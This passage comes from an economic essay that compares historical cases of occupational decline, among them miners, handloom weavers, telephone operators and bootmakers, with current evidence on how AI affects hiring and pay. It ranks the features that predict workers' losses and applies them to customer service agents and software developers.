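The forecasts may not transfer well to an occupation that disappears. Displaced Swedes could usually look for the same kind of work elsewhere, and those who recovered best did so largely by returning to their old industry. If that industry no longer needed their occupation, some people who looked safe would do much worse than predicted. The study also did not test whether a feature such as schooling caused the smaller losses or was only correlated with the cause.

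### Why five cases cannot settle the matter

Estimating how much each of seven features mattered would require at least eight cases, even with perfect measurements. With five cases, many different sets of weights would fit the history exactly. Only three cases have measured outcomes, and almost any explanation based on two features would fit them.

The features also tend to occur together. British miners left a fast-shrinking industry in remote places during a period of high unemployment, and many had specialised skills and high pay. Their losses fit nearly every explanation, so they cannot show which features mattered. Modern data have the same problem to a lesser degree. Braxton and Taska found that computer requirements rose most in occupations with older workers, so a study of technology also has to account for age.

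Comparing workers within one case is more useful than adding another famous case. Operators of different ages faced the same cutover, and American coal workers who moved had held the same jobs as those who stayed. These comparisons hold many other things constant, but they cannot show the effect of a feature that was the same for everyone, such as the national unemployment rate in the year the pits closed.

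Uneven records also distort the comparison. Weavers petitioned Parliament for thirty years and miners went on strike for a year, so both left extensive records of distress. Elevator operators left little evidence. That is what we would expect from a slow decline that harmed few people, but also from a harsh decline among workers who had no union and never petitioned anyone. The poorly documented declines therefore seem mild partly because any harm went unrecorded.

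Schneider and Vipond argue that writers on the future of work rely on simplified accounts of the British Industrial Revolution, which make past transitions look easier than they were. They add that recent decades alone offer few examples and little variety in the conditions workers faced.

Choosing cases by a rule instead of by fame would reduce this problem. Edin and colleagues did this in their Swedish study and found an average loss far below the miners', but most of the occupations they studied survived. Bessen's list of occupations that disappeared from the American census would be a closer match. By 2010, 38 had disappeared for various reasons, but nobody has followed the workers in most of them. Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) also describe systematic evidence on technology's long-run effect on demand for labour as limited.

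Finally, researchers measured outcomes differently in different cases, which may explain some of the gap between the telephone operators' modest losses and the miners' large ones. They checked on the operators once, ten years later, and used an occupation score in place of pay. The same method would have missed the steep early fall in the miners' earnings.

### Ranking the features

| Rank | Feature | Support | Visible in advance? | Main reason for doubt |
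|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age and years in the trade | Strong | Yes | People near retirement have fewer years of pay to lose |
| 2 | State of the wider economy | Strong | Rarely | American coal workers lost heavily during an expansion |
| 3 | Similar-paying jobs nearby | Fairly strong | Partly | Employers may not hire the displaced workers |
| 4 | Occupation-specific skill and wage premium | Moderate | Premium yes, skill partly | Weavers had an easily learned trade and still did badly |
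| 5 | Speed compared with turnover | Moderate | Turnover yes, speed partly | Weavers became poor before any jobs went |
| 6 | Geographic concentration | Moderate | Yes | Moving away did not help American coal workers |
| 7 | Falling pay or lost jobs | Weak | Partly | Only one main case shrank through pay first |

The order of the middle ranks is a judgement and depends on the question. Speed ranks fifth as a guide to how much a displaced worker loses, but it would rank first as a guide to how many workers an employer will dismiss.

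## What can these cases tell us about displacement by AI?

The historical cases are a better guide to which workers AI could hurt most than to how many it will displace. In the United States, employers have hired fewer young people for work that AI can do, but so far they have not dismissed large numbers of the workers already doing it. There is good evidence that hiring has fallen but weaker evidence that AI caused the fall, and the evidence for forecasts is weaker still.

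### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which handles payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of their work a language model could take over.

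Between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups. It rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The economists' main figure compares the two:

Shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

There were 19 percent fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI than if their numbers had kept pace with those of other young workers. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of workers of all ages in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent. Firms hired fewer young people but did not lose more of them, and base pay did not adjust similarly.

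In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with the organisation RAISE US. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict, a gap of about 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* describes the missing workers as "not being hired in the first place."

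The size of the fall fits that explanation. Employment fell by 700,000 from roughly 32.6 million, or about 2 percent in three and a half years, which is much slower than the rate of retirement. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The end of the boom could explain why employment fell, but by itself it should have brought employment back to the old trend, not 1.5 million below it.

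New graduates may have lost pay as well as jobs. In *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) found that employment among graduates with the college majors most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Orr and colleagues rated each major by the occupations its graduates had usually entered, so the ratings do not depend on what happened once AI tools spread.

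Later cohorts of young women lost much less after a telephone cutover, but those figures are averages for all young women in a city, while the graduate figures cover only the most exposed majors.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a household survey to compare the unemployment rate of graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with the rate in the four previous summers. The rate had not risen significantly, either on its own or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result.

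Both studies could be right. If a fifth of graduates had highly exposed majors, a 5-point fall in their employment would lower employment among all graduates by only one point, which is hard to detect in a household survey. A graduate who waits tables also counts as employed, as did the teenagers who took other jobs when they could no longer become telephone operators.

Few workers report losing a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said it had led to a promotion. The question could not count people who were never hired, and workers don't always know why they lost a job.

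### Is AI the cause?

Some of the decline in job advertisements began too early for AI to be responsible. The Economist cites a paper by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, which found that advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT was released. The paper also found that they fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones. If AI were replacing beginners in particular, we would expect junior advertisements to fall more.

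Studies of the whole workforce have mostly found little change. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates.

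The most obvious rival explanation is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect employment generally but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

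Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused, and they concede three weaknesses. Exposed occupations were already diverging from others at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap between them shrinks after accounting for the education an occupation requires. It is also larger in the ADP data, which contain few very small firms, than in national surveys.

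AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring of young people, but nobody has established how much. The steady national figures are only weak evidence against an effect, because losses confined to young people in some occupations would barely change them. Citywide employment rates likewise did not show the telephone operators' losses.

### Who could adapt

An occupation's exposure to AI does not show how well its workers would cope with losing their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) therefore scores 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the American workforce, on their workers' capacity to adapt. According to Brookings, the score draws on workers' savings and age, the density of their local labour market, and how easily they could use their skills elsewhere.

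Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and have a low capacity to adapt. Women make up 86 percent of that group, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

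The historical evidence supports the choice of traits fairly well. It is strongest for age and moderate for transferable skill. Swedish workers who lost their jobs in thinly populated places did much worse than those in cities. None of the five main cases includes a measure of savings. Savings probably help people wait for a better job, as some displaced carpet workers did in the 1960s, but probably don't make employers more willing to hire them.

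The score does not measure employers' willingness to hire, which mattered a great deal for older telephone operators. It also leaves out any pay premium workers earn in their current job. Displaced miners lost part of their pay wherever they went, and highly paid office workers could too, even with good savings and a degree.

An average for each occupation also hides differences within it. In the Swedish study of declining occupations, the worst-paid third of workers in each occupation lost several times as much as the average. Manning and Aguirre have probably identified a vulnerable group correctly, but the 26.5 million others will include many people who would do badly. The score also covers people who already have jobs, but most of the measured losses so far have fallen on people trying to get one.

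### What may be different about AI

Past transitions are worth studying because they are over. Current data cover less than four years of generative AI, and a study that followed British miners for only four years would have missed most of what they lost. Schneider and Vipond argue for more research into past technological shocks for a similar reason.

Telephone exchanges almost stopped training operators once preparations for dialling began, while most existing operators still had jobs. A fall in hiring can therefore be the first stage of a transition that later displaces existing workers, so the present pattern in the early data on AI does not show that experienced workers are safe.

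However, there is good reason to doubt that the old cases apply to AI, which affects many occupations at once, whereas a telephone cutover removed about 2 percent of the jobs held by young women in one city. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem 2026) reports on three scenarios from the AI company Anthropic. Losing one white-collar job in five over four years would mean a decline of about 5.4 percent a year, while British coal mines lost jobs almost three times as fast.

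But attrition works less well across a whole sector than in one occupation. A clerk who quits to work for another firm reduces one employer's staff without reducing the number of clerks. If every employer is cutting back, the total falls only when people retire, die, move to manual work or stop working. At 2.5 percent a year, deaths and retirements would remove about 10 percent of white-collar workers in four years, half of what the scenario requires, even if no young people entered office work.

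The disappearance of hand spinning was comparable in scale to the displacement that automation may cause in the United States. Hand spinning employed about 8 percent of the British population in 1770. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that roughly 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade, or 6 to 16 million depending on how fast automation spreads. Eleven million is about 3 percent of the US population. The precedent is not reassuring, because Schneider found women in many parishes still short of work sixty years after hand spinning declined.

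AI may also affect the jobs that displaced workers would normally move into. Many of the young women who could not become operators went into office work instead, and clerical jobs are now among the most exposed to AI. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly 11 million Americans without four-year degrees work in highly exposed "gateway" occupations, which have traditionally led to better-paid work, and that AI could erode almost half of the routes from these occupations to higher-paying ones.

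Displaced workers who move into a growing occupation may lose that work too. Some hand spinners took up handloom weaving, the obvious choice because it was growing, and power looms then destroyed that trade as well. A stronger reason for optimism is that forecasters tend to miss new employers, as anyone counting office jobs in 1920 would have done. McKinsey expects growth in healthcare, construction and management, but about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential, and only about one displaced worker in seven could move with little or no retraining. Women who went from school to typing jobs in the 1920s needed less preparation.

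The most important difference between AI and these cases is speed. AT&T took almost sixty years to complete its switch to dialling. Almost half of American workers already use AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, and AI's score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent between 2023 and 2024.

Workers can adopt a tool much faster than firms reorganise around it. AT&T was slow to automate call switching because it was tied to billing, numbering, prices and customers' habits, and many office jobs are tied to other work in the same way. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year workplaces used AI widely enough to affect graduates' unemployment. They also report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has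 said AI has so far displaced fewer people than he expected.

Only part of AT&T's delay is likely to recur. The company also had to manufacture switches, replace handsets and wait for copper, but a firm that uses AI in one department can extend it to another without new machinery. AI adoption will probably be slower than the technology allows but still much faster than the switch to dialling was. That would leave current workers less time to reach retirement than English bootmakers had.

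### Weavers or bootmakers?

Acemoglu and Johnson take the handloom weavers as a warning that pay may not rise with output per worker, as many economists expect it to. They argue that pay depends on what one more worker adds to output, which automation can reduce even while output per worker rises.

For example, suppose ten clerks each answer 100 letters a day. Software then answers nine letters in ten, and one clerk can handle the rest. Output per clerk has risen tenfold, but the firm has no use for the other nine unless customers send ten times as many letters or the firm finds them new work.

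Acemoglu and Johnson think workers gain from automation when it creates enough growth elsewhere or comes with new tasks, and when workers have enough power to claim a share. British weavers met neither condition. Most could not vote, and the law forbade them to bargain together. Wages rose more widely after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry had created new kinds of work, and later as unions grew and more people could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that the weavers' experience could be repeated if firms use AI mainly to replace and monitor people, but argue that firms and governments can choose to develop AI that gives workers better information.

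The case of the economist David Ricardo shows how easily an early success can mislead. He told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but had changed his mind by 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson think economists had generalised from spinning, where growing trade seemed to absorb displaced workers quickly. Schneider's evidence suggests that even in spinning this mostly did not happen.

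The argument that the outcome depends on choice is plausible but hard to test. Young people's employment has held up better where workers use AI as an aid, which fits Acemoglu and Johnson's distinction. But some tasks are easier to hand over completely, so the difference may depend more on the work than on anyone's decision. The dockworkers' experience is better evidence that bargaining power matters, although trade was also growing.

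The bootmakers are a more hopeful case. Mechanisation eliminated about two-thirds of the old craft jobs and created nearly as many new ones, and few working bootmakers were displaced. Platypus Economics uses the case to argue that people can easily picture the jobs a technology will destroy but not those it will create. Vipond cautions that a faster change might have been harsher on workers, a concern that applies directly to AI.

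This reading also depends on young people choosing other careers. People who might have become apprentice bootmakers did so, but the evidence on today's students is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis suggesting that students may be adjusting their choice of major faster than in earlier shifts. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* does not find that students are avoiding degrees exposed to AI.

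The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is based on pay and the other on the number of jobs. Handloom weaving was still gaining workers while its pay collapsed, so it would have looked like a success from job counts alone. The hopeful case, craft bootmaking, can't be judged by pay because nobody knows what the remaining bootmakers earned.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations by how much people actually use AI in them. It found no detectable loss of jobs in the most exposed occupations, but real wage growth there was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, and service workers and the lowest-paid were worst affected. The ADP data showed the opposite, with jobs adjusting and base pay not. The ADP data deserve more weight because they are much more detailed on who holds each job, but a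 study that looked only at employment could miss a decline like the weavers'.

### Customer service agents and software developers

Customer service and software development are both highly exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the ADP study, found that young people's employment fell in both. But the two occupations differ in most of the features that separated harsh transitions from mild ones.

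Those features help predict what happens to workers if their occupation shrinks. Whether it shrinks depends mainly on demand. If each developer can produce four times as much software, customers must want four times as much for every developer to stay employed. That is possible, since many organisations want software they cannot afford. Customers are much less likely to want to make four times as many calls to a helpline, so the number of agents is more likely to fall.

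The table applies the seven features to both occupations. The predictions assume that employers need fewer people.

| Feature | Customer service agents | Software developers | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and years in the trade | After the same layoff, agents over 45 lose a larger share of pay than those under 30 | The same, even if experienced developers are less likely to be laid off | Older and younger workers lose similar shares |
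| Wider economy | Losses are at least twice as large when unemployment is above 8 percent as when it is below 5 | The same | Losses are similar in booms and slumps |
| Similar-paying jobs nearby | Many take worse-paid work, because clerical jobs are shrinking too | Many find similar pay in industries that used to employ few developers | Most agents soon match their old pay, or developers' jobs do not spread to new industries |
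| Occupation-specific skill and wage premium | A small lasting loss | A large lasting loss for those who leave the occupation | Agents who change occupation lose a larger share of pay than developers who do |
| Speed compared with turnover | Numbers fall mainly because firms stop replacing people who leave | Dismissals rise once jobs disappear faster than people leave the occupation | Layoffs account for most of the fall in agents, or developers' jobs disappear quickly with few dismissals |
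| Geographic concentration | The worst losses are in small towns that depend on a call centre | Losses are smaller, because most developers live near many other employers | Agents in small towns recover as well as those in cities |
| Falling pay or lost jobs | Pay per call falls among contractors before employees lose their jobs | Freelancers' rates fall before salaried jobs disappear | Rates hold up while jobs disappear |

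High turnover is the main protection for call-centre agents, because it lets an employer cut their numbers without dismissing many people. As at the telephone exchanges, though, those left at the end would be the ones who had meant to stay. Route Fifty's *Report warns of AI’s impact on non-college grads’ careers* (2026) includes customer service among the highly exposed jobs of workers without degrees, so a long-serving agent may not qualify for many growing occupations.

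The table's two predictions for developers, similar pay elsewhere and large losses, apply to different people. Hospitals or small manufacturers could start hiring developers, as many industries once started hiring secretaries, and developers who find that work may lose little. Those who leave the occupation would lose an unusually high salary, and their position would be closer to that of Turkish miners who could not find another mine.

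The historical cases and measures of adaptability also conflict most sharply here. An index based on savings and transferable skills will tend to rate well-paid professionals as able to cope, while the miners' experience suggests that well-paid workers can lose the most pay. Both could be right if developers lose more pay but suffer less hardship, so a fair test must record savings, periods without work and health as well as earnings.

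The prediction about falling pay is the least secure, because it rests on the weavers alone. It should apply best to work that, like weaving, is paid by the piece and easy to enter. Small freelance coding jobs fit this description, especially now that AI lets people with little training attempt them. The prediction should apply less to salaried developers, whose jobs are harder to enter and whose employers seldom cut salaries directly.

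Researchers can already check some of these predictions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses ADP payroll records to track employment by experience and exposure to AI, so it would show whether employment has begun to fall among experienced workers. Testing the predictions about pay requires following each worker after the job ends, and ADP's records don't cover people who move to a firm that uses a different payroll company.
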